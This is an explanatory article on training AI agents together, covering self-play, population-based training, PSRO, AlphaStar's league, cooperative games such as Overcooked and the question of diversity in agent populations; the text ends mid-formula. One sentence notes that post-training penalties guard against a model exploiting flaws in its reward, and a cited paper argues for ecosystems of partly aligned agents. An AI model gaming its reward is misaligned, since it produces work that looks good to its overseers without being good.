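# Training AI agents together as a source of diversity, role-play and plural values

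## What it means to train agents together

Multi-agent training means training several AI agents in one run, so that what each agent does affects what the others learn. The agents may compete in a game, share a task, set one another problems, argue opposite sides of a question or grade one another's answers. The best-known results came from programs that mastered Go, chess and poker by playing against themselves. Researchers now apply the same idea to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Besides better performance, they hope that agents trained together might come to differ from one another in useful ways, unlike many copies of one model.

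### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent is a system that observes a situation and chooses an action. Its policy assigns a probability to each available action in every situation. A reward is a number that scores the outcome, and reinforcement learning is a family of methods that change a policy by trial and error so that it earns more reward.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates these terms with a thermostat whose target is 70°F. It reads the room's temperature, turns the heater on or off, and earns one point whenever the temperature lies within two degrees of the target. Its first policy is close to random, and the room swings between hot and cold. Over many episodes the training algorithm makes the rewarded choices more likely, until the policy amounts to heating the room when it is cold and stopping when it is warm. In symbols, training looks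 for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_{t}\Big],$$

the expected total of the rewards $r_t$ over time, where a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

The thermostat's room obeys fixed physics. A chess player's situation depends on an opponent, and if the opponent is learning too, a move that won last week may lose today. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a non-stationary environment: from where each agent stands, the world itself keeps changing. Any other agent in the same game or task is a co-player, whether or not it is learning. An agent's best response to given co-players is the policy that earns the most against them,

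$$BR_i(\pi_{-i}) = \arg\max_{\pi_i} u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}),$$

where $u_i$ is agent $i$'s payoff and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's policies. Much of what goes right or wrong when agents train together comes down to that $\pi_{-i}$. In rock-paper-scissors the best response to a player who always shows rock is paper, which is a terrible policy against scissors. Change the company and the best policy changes with it.

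### From base model to adapter

A language model acquires its abilities in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, developers train it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert notes that a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?"

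Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on example answers, then train it towards responses that people prefer. They often finish with reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from a verifier, a program that checks answers, for instance by running code. The terms from the thermostat example still apply loosely: the prompt is the situation, the whole response counts as one action, and a single reward scores it. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, to guard against the model exploiting flaws in the reward. This penalty may also keep agents that share a starting model similar to one another.

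Parameters are the adjustable numbers that fix a large model's behaviour, and retraining all of them for each member of a group would take a lot of computation and memory. Adapters avoid most of this. The standard kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes each weight matrix $W$ of the base model and adds to it a product $BA$ of two thin matrices. Training changes only these two matrices. *EpiLoRA* (2026) gives the typical inner dimension of the product as 16 to 128, small enough that an adapter holds a fraction of a percent of the model's parameters and one base can support thousands of variants. *PopuLoRA* (2026) attaches "teacher" and "student" adapters to a single frozen code-writing model, where the base takes up tens of gigabytes and each adapter tens of megabytes. Adapters therefore make a population of language-model agents practical, but they also mean that its members share nearly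 all of their parameters.

### Alone, with copies, with a fixed cast, or in a population

An agent that trains alone meets tasks but no co-players, while in self-play it meets copies or past versions of itself. Self-play needs no outside opponent, and the opposition grows stronger as the learner does, but the agent practises only against its own habits. For example, two copies that meet in a corridor might both learn to step left, which lets them pass each other but makes either one collide with a stranger who steps right. *Quantifying Agent Interaction in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cost-efficient Generalization* (2023) similarly argues that self-play agents generalise poorly to new partners because in training they learn only how to collaborate with themselves.

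A developer can instead assemble a group of partners first, then train one new agent with all of them while the partners stay fixed. *PopGen* (2026) does this in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a generated pool of partners designed to behave differently from one another.

In a population, several agents train during the same run, each with its own parameters, and each affects the others' training. In *Quantifying Agent Interaction*, the agents start from different random seeds and train in parallel, and the training program keeps replacing each learner's partners with the latest version of a randomly chosen agent from the group. Some developers also delete weak members and copy strong ones, which is population-based training in the strict sense. The literature also uses "population" more loosely. For Zhang and colleagues, a policy population can be an archive whose older members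 may have stopped learning long ago. Each round trains a new policy against opponents drawn from the archive, then adds that policy to it.

Language model agents can be arranged in more ways because they can talk. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) lists discussions in which every agent has the same role, pairs in which a challenger proposes problems for a solver, and agents that delegate parts of a task to copies of themselves. It also makes a criticism similar to the one about self-play, that agents trained within a single structure or role are unprepared for tasks that call for another.

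Agents can also be trained together without communicating. *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which two models answer the same question many times without seeing each other's work. Each model's majority answer becomes the other's target, so a response earns a reward of 1 if it matches the other model's majority answer and 0 if it does not. No human supplies a correct answer. The models share no parameters, but each one's training depends on the other's answers.

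### Siblings and peers

Sibling agents are further trained from the same base model. Peer agents have roughly equal standing and interact during training as partners, rivals or critics. Two agents can be siblings without being peers, and vice versa.

In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) train models that are both siblings, with a common origin, and peers, which influence one another as they learn. They copy one base model several times, making some copies generators that propose answers and others critics that revise them. They have the whole group debate, then train each copy on a separate set of data drawn from its own contributions. Siblings that have no influence on one another while they learn are also common. Lambert describes recent industrial recipes in which developers train a specialist for each domain from a shared start, then distil the specialists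 into a single final model. Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, had nine such specialists. Yang and colleagues pair models from different families, which are peers but not siblings.

### Three things called diversity

Suppose three agents book journeys for the same client. One searches for trains, another for coaches, and the third combines the two. All three would accept an extra hour of travel to save ten pounds. All three also overlook that the clocks go forward on a Sunday in March, so every connection they book for that day is off by an hour.

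Behavioural diversity is how differently agents act in the same situation. It is high here, so the group would look varied to someone who saw only the bookings. Value diversity is how differently agents weigh aims and norms. The three agents have none, because they all trade off time and money in the same way. Error diversity is how far agents avoid making the same mistakes on the same cases. They have none of this either, so a client who asked all three for a second opinion would receive three different itineraries with the same fault.

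Error diversity makes a second opinion useful. If three agents each fail independently on 20% of cases, a majority vote among them fails on about 10%. If they all fail on the same 20%, the vote does no better than a single agent. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, defines this kind of diversity as weakly correlated errors and distinguishes it from spread among the answers. Three forecasters who give an event chances of 60%, 75% and 95% disagree considerably, but if the event does not happen, all three estimates were too high. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) makes finer distinctions, with separate measures of how models produce their outputs, what the outputs mean, and how often two models share a wrong answer.

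Diversity of values needs a different measure. *Beyond Alignment* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a property of a group rather than of any single agent. Every agent in the group answers the same survey of social values. The researchers then compute the distance between each pair of answer sheets, divide it by the largest distance possible, and average over all pairs. They distinguish this from alignment, which they define by comparing each agent with the human culture it should represent. A group can do well on alignment while its members give much the same answers, if all of them drift towards a cultural average. However, a survey records only the values that agents profess. An agent's answers about thrift may not match how it handles a client's money, so a survey score is at best a partial measure of how agents weigh values when they act.

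### Mode collapse

Mode collapse is the narrowing of a model's outputs to a few typical ones. For example, a model that could write many different stories might keep writing the same few with the names changed.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure mode collapse by taking the probability that two independent answers from a model to the same prompt match, and dividing it by the same probability for the population the model should represent. Suppose people asked to name a colour pick each of four colours equally often, so that two answers match 25% of the time. If a model names one of the colours 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, two of its answers match with probability $0.7^2 + 3 \times 0.1^2 = 0.52$. The ratio is about 2, which means the model offers roughly half as many effective choices as the people do. A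 ratio above 1 is mode collapse. Skobelev and colleagues also found ratios below 1, where the model's answers are more spread out than the people's. Which of the two occurs depends on the model and the dataset, so collapse is a common but not inevitable result of training.

A loss of output diversity is easy to miss. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found that post-trained models gave less varied outputs than their base model, and that the stage at which the variety disappeared varied with the composition of the training data. Vocabulary often stayed varied while the meanings converged. In those cases, a count of distinct phrases would not have detected the loss.

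Strictly, mode collapse concerns the outputs of one model. Even if each member of a population gives a narrow range of answers, the group can still produce a wide range if its members differ from one another. If they all narrow to the same few answers, fifty members offer little more variety than one.

### The claims, and the main doubt

The case for training agents together consists of five claims, which different people make for different reasons.

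- Joint training produces variety. Subramaniam and colleagues argue that separate data and separate roles keep a group's reasoning diverse over many rounds of training, whereas a single model trained repeatedly on its own output becomes fixated on a small range of responses.
- It makes agents robust with strangers. *PopGen* treats diversity among training partners as the main driver of an agent's ability to adapt to new ones. The usual check is cross-play, which pairs agents with partners from separate training runs.
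- Agents learn to cooperate. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers at the company that makes Claude report that agents already use one another competently as tools, but stumble when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers with goals of their own. Practice among such peers looks like the natural remedy.
- Agents gain command of roles. A persona is a character or role that a developer prompts or trains a model to play, and the thought is that an agent holds a persona better after other agents have pushed against it.
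- A mixed population resists the imposition of one set of values. *Agentic Neurodivergence as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025) argues for an ecosystem of competing, partly aligned agents in which no single system dominates. Pluralism, the aim that AI systems reflect several reasonable sets of values, is a neighbouring idea.

One of these claims can be true without the others. The three booking agents fit the first claim well but don't support the last. Competition does not guarantee plural values either, since rivals can compete hard for a prize while having all the same priorities.

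The main doubt about all five concerns the agents' common origin. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) favour groups of diverse agents but reject several easy ways of creating them. Many current models contain "experts", sub-networks that handle different inputs, but these train together under one objective on a shared backbone and so, the philosophers argue, share the same blind spots. A model told to criticise its own work has a similar problem, because the critic has the same gaps in its training data. They rank three sources of difference between agents: random sampling, different prompts, and a different underlying model, with the last most likely to keep agents from making the same errors. Sibling agents with separate adapters fall between the second and the third, because their weights differ only in a small part added to a common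 base.

Joint training can correct a mistake when one agent is right where another is wrong. But if all the agents inherited the mistake from the same model, they won't disagree about it, and a reward for agreeing with one's peers will strengthen it. Yang and colleagues say their own method risks reinforcing the same incorrect answers when agents are highly similar. Anthropic calls agents on the same model "low variance" and warns that when one of them makes a bad decision, many others will probably make it too. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that even bringing in models from other families barely reduced the errors that models had in common.

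## How a population is selected, copied and matched

Anyone training a population of agents has to decide which agents keep learning and which opponents or partners each one is matched with. DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) developed most of the standard methods on games between 2017 and 2020. Those game-playing systems are no longer current, but researchers have applied their selection and matching rules to language models, where some of the rules' weaknesses remain.

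### Train, rank, copy, perturb

A training run depends on settings that the agent does not learn, such as how far to move the parameters at each update (the learning rate) or how strongly to encourage random exploration. These settings are hyperparameters. A developer can try many of them in parallel and keep the best run, which spends most of the computation on poor settings, or try them one after another, which takes a long time. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, combined the two approaches. Their algorithm runs as follows:

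1. Start many models in parallel, each with its own random parameters and randomly chosen hyperparameters.
2. Train each one by ordinary methods for a while. In the game experiments this meant one to ten million steps of play.
3. Score each model, for instance by its average reward over the last ten games.
4. Rank the population. Overwrite any model in the bottom fifth with the parameters and hyperparameters of a model picked at random from the top fifth.
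5. Multiply each hyperparameter of the new copy by 1.2 or 0.8, at random, and resume training from the copied parameters.
6. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the single best model.

Each model goes through steps 3 to 5 whenever it has trained for long enough, without waiting for the others. In a variant of step 4, a model compares itself with one other model picked at random and copies it only if it is clearly better.

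A toy problem in the same paper shows why copying helps. The task is to bring two numbers, both starting at 0.9, down to zero, and the score is 1.2 minus the sum of their squares. One model can reduce only the first number and another only the second, so each alone gets stuck at about $1.2 - 0.9^2 = 0.39$. If the weaker model copies the stronger one's numbers every four steps, then continues in a slightly altered direction (perturbation), the pair reaches the maximum of 1.2. Most of the gain came from copying, and perturbation added only a little.

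The method also worked on harder problems. On 15 three-dimensional navigation and memory tasks, the best of 40 agents averaged 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for a random search with the same number of agents. On four Atari games, the method scored 181%, compared with 147% for random search. It also slightly improved English-to-German translation, so it was applied to language models within its first year.

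Each agent in these experiments played its own copy of the game, and the rest of the population affected it only through the copying.

### How copying winners reduces variety

Suppose a population begins with ten unrelated agents, and two of them have no descendants after the first round of copying. The algorithm cannot bring those lineages back, so the number of surviving lineages can fall but never rise. Jaderberg and colleagues drew the family trees of two of their populations and found that every final agent descended from the same initial one. They attributed this partly to the method's greediness, since each replacement copies a single better agent. Several large lineages survived for much of the run, though, so the population explored more than one promising option before it settled.

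A population of agents can lose variety even when no agent is more skilled than another. Random copying would be enough, just as surnames die out in a small village although none is better than the rest. Selection speeds up the loss and removes unusual agents in particular. An agent with a mediocre average score is among the first removed, even if it is the only one that handles some rare case correctly.

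Step 5 restores limited variety because it changes only the hyperparameters. A newly copied agent behaves exactly like its parent, and the two diverge only as they train further. Diversity also depends on population size. Populations of ten or fewer agents gave worse and more variable results, which Jaderberg and colleagues attribute to too little diversity to escape mediocre solutions. Populations of 20 to 40 agents were enough for consistent gains.

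### Why self-play can go in circles

Once agents play against each other, ranking them becomes a problem too. If a grandmaster beats a club player and the club player beats a beginner, the grandmaster will beat the beginner. A game in which this always holds is transitive, and its players form a ladder. Zhang and colleagues define a non-transitive game as one with at least three policies for which

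$$u(\pi_i,\pi_j)>0,\quad u(\pi_j,\pi_k)>0,\quad\text{but}\quad u(\pi_i,\pi_k)\le 0,$$

where $u$ is the first policy's payoff against the second. In rock-paper-scissors, paper beats rock and rock beats scissors, but paper loses to scissors.

An agent that learns rock-paper-scissors by naive self-play always trains against its latest version. Suppose it starts by showing rock. The best response to rock is paper, so it learns paper. Its opponent, a copy of itself, now shows paper too, so it learns scissors, and after the third round it is back to rock. Each version beats the one before it in every game, so a developer who compares each version only with the previous one would see unbroken progress. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) describes the pattern more generally, as an agent getting better against one opponent while getting worse against another.

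Now suppose the developer keeps all three versions and trains a newcomer against an equal mixture of them. With 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, rock earns

$$\tfrac13(0)+\tfrac13(-1)+\tfrac13(+1)=0,$$

and so do paper and scissors. No move pays better than any other, so the newcomer has nothing to chase. The equal mixture is the game's Nash equilibrium, a choice of policy for every player from which nobody gains by switching alone.

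The population needs all three moves. Against an equal mixture of only rock and paper, paper scores half a point on average and scissors scores zero, so a newcomer would learn paper, which the population already has.

Self-play nevertheless did very well at chess and Go. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in games where both players see everything and one's gain is the other's loss. In games with hidden information, such as poker, or games that mix conflict with common interest, it can oscillate and produce a policy that opponents can easily exploit.

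### Spinning tops

Most games that people play for pleasure have both a ladder of strength and cycles. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes a general shape for them. If you stack all the possible strategies for a game by overall strength, and draw each level as wide as the amount of cycling among the strategies there, the stack looks like a spinning top. It is narrow at the bottom because very few strategies lose to everything. It is wide in the middle because many styles of similar strength counter one another, as particular chess openings do. It narrows again towards the top because the strongest strategies vary less in style.

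They proved only part of this picture. The proof relies on the fact that players can use their early moves to send messages. Suppose each player can convey $n$ bits of information before either a win or a loss becomes impossible. Then one can construct $2^n$ strategies, each of which opens by signalling its own serial number. After the exchange both players look up their two numbers in a table that says who should win, and they play out that result. The table can contain anything, including one enormous cycle. Tic-tac-toe allows about 5.6 bits, enough for any pattern of results among 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. (This does not contradict the convergence of self-play in such games, which concerns where training ends up. A network that only approximates the best response may still circle for a long time on the way.)

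The theorem's proof uses strategies that encode a serial number in their opening moves, which nobody does when playing Go. The theorem establishes that the middle of the spinning top is extremely wide, but Czarnecki and colleagues say it does not establish the whole shape.

Another of their results connects the shape to population size. In a simplified game, strategies fall into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, and cycles occur only within layers. Training repeatedly replaces one member of the population with a strategy that beats every current member. If the population is smaller than a layer, the replacement may come from the same layer, and training can keep cycling within that layer. If the population contains the entire layer, a strategy that beats every member must come from a higher layer. For example, rock, paper and scissors form a layer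 of three, and only a strategy from a higher layer could beat all of them. A game without cycles has one strategy in each layer, so ordinary self-play, with a population of one, is enough.

The size of the population an agent needs therefore depends on how many playing styles counter one another around its current skill level. The population can shrink as the agent approaches the top, and an agent that begins by imitating skilled humans may skip the level with the most such styles. There is no simple way to find how many styles that level contains without searching the entire game, so the result explains why populations help, but developers can't use it to work out how many agents to train.

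To test for this shape, Czarnecki and colleagues examined nine real games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, a 3×3 version of Go and StarCraft II. Even tic-tac-toe has more than $10^{567}$ distinct strategies, so they sampled. For most games they took standard search programs, varied how far ahead these looked, and ran each setting with different random seeds. They added programs that try to lose, to cover the weakest play at the bottom of the spinning top. This gave about 1,000 agents per game. They then played all the agents against each other and grouped them by Nash clustering, which finds the equilibrium mixture, puts the strategies in that mixture into the first cluster, removes them, and repeats with the rest. A large cluster means that many strategies are needed to cover one another's weaknesses.

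All nine games showed the spinning-top shape. Three other games, all artificial, did not. One of these was Blotto, a game about dividing troops between battlefields, in which the clusters keep growing as play improves.

They also ran a simple learning procedure in each game with populations of different sizes. Small populations cycled, and somewhat larger ones improved but got stuck in cycles at a higher level. Above a critical size, training reached the best strategy in almost every experiment. In an artificial game made entirely of cycles, no population size helped.

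The weak point of this evidence is the sampling. Different seeds of the same search program may not differ the way human styles do, and the StarCraft strategies came from a single AI system's training run.

### A test on human chess

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) studied human players for this reason in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*. They collected more than a billion games from two online chess servers, sampling 120,000 a month from the larger one. They measured cycling by Nash clustering and by counting loops of three, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. On both measures, cycling peaked at ratings between 1300 and 1700, as the spinning top model predicts. Most players are also in this range, and Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that the cycles may be one reason so many people get stuck there.

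When they ran the learning procedure on these data, it converged for starting populations of 50 or more, and the clusters were never much larger than 50. They caution that the two numbers need not match exactly, because covering one cluster does not guarantee that training will cover the next.

The chess data support the hypothesis less directly than their volume suggests. A "strategy" in this study is a narrow band of ratings, so a cycle means that the average player in one band beats the average player in another, and so on back to the first band. Such cycles are weak evidence about individual styles. Where two bands had no games between them, Sanjaya and colleagues filled in the result predicted by the players' ratings, and the rating formula allows no cycles. These gaps are probably most common at the extremes, where there are few players, so some of the narrowing at the ends may come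 from the method.

### Policy-space response oracles

A developer who wants a population to cover many styles needs a way to find them. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gave a general procedure called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). Each player keeps a growing set of policies. A table records how every policy does against every other, and a solver uses it to choose a mixture $\sigma$ over the policies. Reinforcement learning then trains an approximate best response to the other players' mixture, $BR_i(\sigma_{-i})$, and the new policy joins the set. The "oracle" is the training method that produces this response.

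In rock-paper-scissors, PSRO with an equilibrium solver might begin with rock alone. The best response is paper, so it is added to the set. With only rock and paper available, paper never loses, so the solver puts all the weight on paper, and the next best response is scissors. Once scissors is added, the solver gives each move a weight of one third. No response now earns more than zero on average, so the process ends.

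PSRO becomes a different older method depending on the solver. Putting all the weight on the opponent's current policy gives ordinary simultaneous learning, where naive self-play cycles. Equal weight on all past policies gives fictitious play, which avoids cycling in two-player zero-sum games (those where one side's gain is the other's loss). Equilibrium weights give double oracle. Lanctot and colleagues argued that fictitious play ignores which opponents matter, so it can keep producing the same response, and that equilibrium weights can leave a policy unprepared for opponents outside the equilibrium. In the example above, scissors trained without meeting rock. Their compromise gives every policy in the set at least a small chance of being the opponent.

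PSRO takes a lot of computation because its table needs an entry for every combination of policies. With ten policies each, two players need 100 entries and four players need 10,000. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies playing games to fill the table as the step that uses the most computation, and proposes a way to avoid it. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) addresses training the responses, which also takes a lot of computation.

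*A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) points out that the theoretical guarantees hold only for two-player zero-sum games. This is a more serious limit for most uses of language models, because the guarantees do not cover cases such as a negotiation among three parties or a team writing software together.

### Capture the Flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) applied population-based training to agents that play with and against each other. Their paper, *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, appeared in *Science* in 2019. Thirty agents learned Capture the Flag, a team game in a three-dimensional maze, from screen pixels. They played two against two on randomly generated maps. The program drew teammates and opponents of similar skill from the population, so that the result was uncertain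 enough to learn from.

The reward for winning came too rarely for agents to learn from it alone, so each agent also had its own internal rewards for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. Population-based training copied and perturbed these rewards along with everything else. Of all the experiments in this section, this one comes closest to a population whose members pursue different goals. But the training selected sets of internal rewards by how often they led to a win and copied the best ones to other agents. Differences in what the agents pursued lasted only as long as they helped with the shared goal of winning.

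Teams of two agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than teams of two experienced human players. The agents had quicker reactions and better aim, but they still won more often than humans when the researchers reduced their accuracy to a human level. In a separate test, two professional games testers practised against a fixed pair of agents. After six hours on one unchanging map, they had charted the agents' usual routes, learned to avoid them and could win consistently. On maps that changed every game, they won only a quarter of the time even after twelve hours. Training on varied maps with varied teammates and opponents had made the agents generally robust, but they still had habits that an opponent could find with enough practice. Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of keeping the population diverse among the method's main limitations.

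### The AlphaStar league

AlphaStar, a DeepMind system for the strategy game StarCraft II, kept its population varied by giving some agents the job of finding other agents' weaknesses, rather than overwriting losers with copies of winners. StarCraft strategies often form cycles, because an army that easily beats one opponent may lose badly to another. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe a league of twelve learning agents, four for each of the game's three races. The program periodically added a frozen copy of an agent to the league as a permanent opponent. After 44 days the league held almost 900 players.

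- Main agents are the ones that the developers want in the end. They spend 35% of their games on self-play and 50% on past players of every kind. The remaining 15% go to earlier main agents that they can no longer beat and to past exploiters. They never restart.
- Main exploiters play only against the main agents, to find their flaws. A main exploiter that is losing badly first practises on earlier, easier versions. Once it beats the main agents in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, the program saves it and sends it back to its starting parameters to look for something new.
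- League exploiters play against everyone, looking for strategies that no player in the league can handle. After each save they have a 25% chance of restarting.

An exploiter does not have to be a good all-round player. It may win with a single trick that stops working once opponents know about it, and it is still useful if the main agent learns to defend against that trick. Restarting the exploiters keeps them from converging on the main agents' style.

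To choose opponents from the archive, AlphaStar uses prioritised fictitious self-play. If $x_B$ is the learner's current win rate against opponent $B$, the probability of meeting $B$ next is

$$P(B)=\frac{(1-x_B)^p}{\sum_{C}(1-x_C)^p},$$

where the sum runs over all candidates and the exponent $p$ sets how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. Take three opponents against which the learner wins 90%, 50% and 20% of its games. With $p=2$ their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, which add up to 0.90. With $p=0$ all three would be equally likely, as in ordinary fictitious play. AlphaStar also has an alternative rule, with weights $x(1-x)$, which favours opponents near the learner's own level and suits agents that are struggling.

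| Learner's win rate | Equal chances ($p=0$) | Favour hard opponents ($p=2$) | Favour even matches, $x(1-x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

An agent that beats 99 opponents and always loses to the hundredth has an average win rate of 99%. If opponents were chosen with equal probability, it would face the opponent it loses to in only 1% of its games, but a human who discovered the same weakness would exploit it every time. Under the prioritised rule, the agent plays nearly all its archive games against that opponent until it learns to win.

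Vinyals and colleagues used Elo ratings to measure what each part contributed in a smaller version of the experiment. A league of main agents alone reached 1540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1824. By the usual Elo formula, the total gain of 284 points corresponds to winning about 84% of games. Self-play without the archive scored nearly as well as the combined method, 1519 against 1540, but it forgot more. Its win rate against its hardest past version averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the methods that kept playing old opponents.

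Much of the league's variety of strategies came from human players, and the league preserved and sharpened it. Every agent began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games. During training, the main agents also received extra reward for following opening plans sampled from those games, and all agents were penalized for straying too far from the imitation policy. An agent trained without any human data was rated 149, below the easiest opponent built into the game.

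Google DeepMind announced in *AlphaStar* (2019) that the system had reached Grandmaster, the highest league of human players, and ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official server. It played under anonymous accounts, so opponents had little chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues note that these matches do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be under repeated play. The Capture the Flag testers suggest that this caveat matters. In the later paper *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, exploiters trained towards specific goals were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's exploiters.

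### What carried over to language models

Language-model training has adopted self-play, prioritised matchmaking and the replacement of weak agents, and *PopuLoRA* uses all three. In its form of self-play, teachers set problems for students, and a version of AlphaStar's matchmaking rule pairs them. Every ten steps, altered copies or blends of stronger adapters replace the weakest quarter of each group. The main experiment has four teachers and four students, far fewer than the 20 to 40 agents that gave consistent gains in the original population-based training. The two settings differ too much for a firm comparison, but a group of four can lose its founding lineages very quickly.

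It is also standard for language models to imitate people before playing against other agents, since a model is trained on an enormous amount of human text before any reinforcement learning begins. If the task is shaped like the spinning top, this head start should reduce the population needed. That shape is more plausible for competitive programming, where a program can check who solved the problem, than for giving advice, where there may be no agreed ranking of skill.

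AlphaStar and much of language-model post-training both penalize drifting from the starting model, but the penalty may have opposite effects on diversity. AlphaStar's starting policy imitated many different human players, so staying close to it preserved a variety of playing styles. Karouzos and colleagues found that a language model that has already been through post-training often gives less varied answers than its base model. Penalizing every member of a population for drifting from such a model would preserve that narrowness.

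## How varied partners prepare an agent for strangers

In a competitive game, a varied population keeps an agent from having weaknesses that a rival could exploit. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) points out that competitive self-play keeps producing new situations because each copy of the agent earns reward by exploiting the other. But in a cooperative game, once two copies have found one way of working together that earns high reward, neither gains by trying another on its own, so exploration stops.

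An agent that has stopped exploring in this way may be useless to any other partner. Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with a partner the agent has never trained with. The term originally covered only partners trained by the same method with a different random seed. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani, 2025) uses a broader sense that also includes people and agents trained by other methods.

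### Private conventions

A simple game in *PopGen* shows the problem. Two agents move around an open space with landmarks to the north, south, east and west, and earn 2 points if they meet at any of them. The researchers trained four agents separately by self-play, then recorded where each one met its own copy. In one repetition, the first agent always went west, the third always north, and the second and fourth always south. If each agent kept to its landmark with any partner, the scores would be as follows:

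| | A (west) | B (south) | C (north) | D (south) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (west) | **2** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (south) | 0 | **2** | 0 | 2 |
| C (north) | 0 | 0 | **2** | 0 |
| D (south) | 0 | 2 | 0 | **2** |

On the diagonal, each agent plays with its own copy and gets the full 2 points. The off-diagonal cells show cross-play, where the average is only 0.33, all of it from B and D, which happened to learn the same convention. A developer who looked only at self-play scores would think all four agents were perfect.

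Cross-play can mislead too. In another repetition, all four agents settled on west, so their cross-play scores would be high even though none had learned to deal with a partner who prefers north. Jha and colleagues raise the same worry about cross-play in general, so they also pair agents trained by different methods.

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes such failures as a shift in the situations an agent meets, because a stranger's play leads to game states that the agent and its training partners seldom reached.

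### Fictitious Co-Play

Most research on this problem uses Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small grid kitchen. They put three onions or tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, plate it and deliver it, and both receive the same reward for each delivery. In one of the five standard kitchens, the cooks have to circle in the same direction to avoid blocking each other. In another, one cook is closer to the ingredients and the other to the serving counter.

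Letting a population learn together is not enough here. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, argue that when everyone shares the reward, agents that keep meeting one another tend to end up playing the same way. Their own method, Fictitious Co-Play, has the partners learn apart:

1. Train 32 agents by self-play, each with a different random seed and no contact with the others.
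2. Save three versions of each agent: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained.
3. Freeze all 96 versions and train a new agent, the cooperator, with partners drawn from them at random.

The cooperator learns a best response to the whole pool. Partners trained from different seeds follow different conventions, and their earlier versions add different levels of skill without extra training. Because the partners are frozen, the cooperator has to do all the adapting.

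Strouse and colleagues tested which kind of variety mattered by removing the partners' earlier versions. They also tried partners with different network designs. The table shows average soup deliveries per game with three kinds of unfamiliar partner.

| Test partner | Full method | Without earlier versions | Without earlier versions, with varied network designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that imitates human players | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
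| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Without the earlier versions, the cooperator made fewer than half as many deliveries with the imitation of a human. Using different network designs made up for part of the loss, but added nothing when the earlier versions were present. The cooperator therefore seems to have gained much of its benefit from practice with less skilled players, as well as with different conventions.

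In an online study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with agents from several training methods. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soup, and people preferred these agents to those trained by self-play, in a population that learned together, or with a model of human play. The population-trained agents and those trained with the human model delivered about the same number of soups when playing with people, but people clearly preferred the latter, so the score did not capture everything that made a good partner. In kitchens with two pots, the Fictitious Co-Play agent used both about equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

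These results show a fairly specific kind of robustness. The agent already knew the kitchens, and both players earned the same reward, so it had to adapt to a stranger's habits and skill but not to different goals. Strouse and colleagues also warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large pool of partners, and that the method doesn't guarantee that an agent respects its partner's preferences or welfare.

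### Rewarding partners for being different

Random seeds produce different partners only by luck, and in the landmark game a set of four self-play agents covered 2.8 of the four landmarks on average. A developer can instead reward the partners for differing. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, do this with entropy, which measures how evenly a probability distribution spreads over its options. They take the average policy of the $n$ partners,

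$$\bar{\pi}(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi^{(i)}(a\mid s),$$

and train the population to maximise

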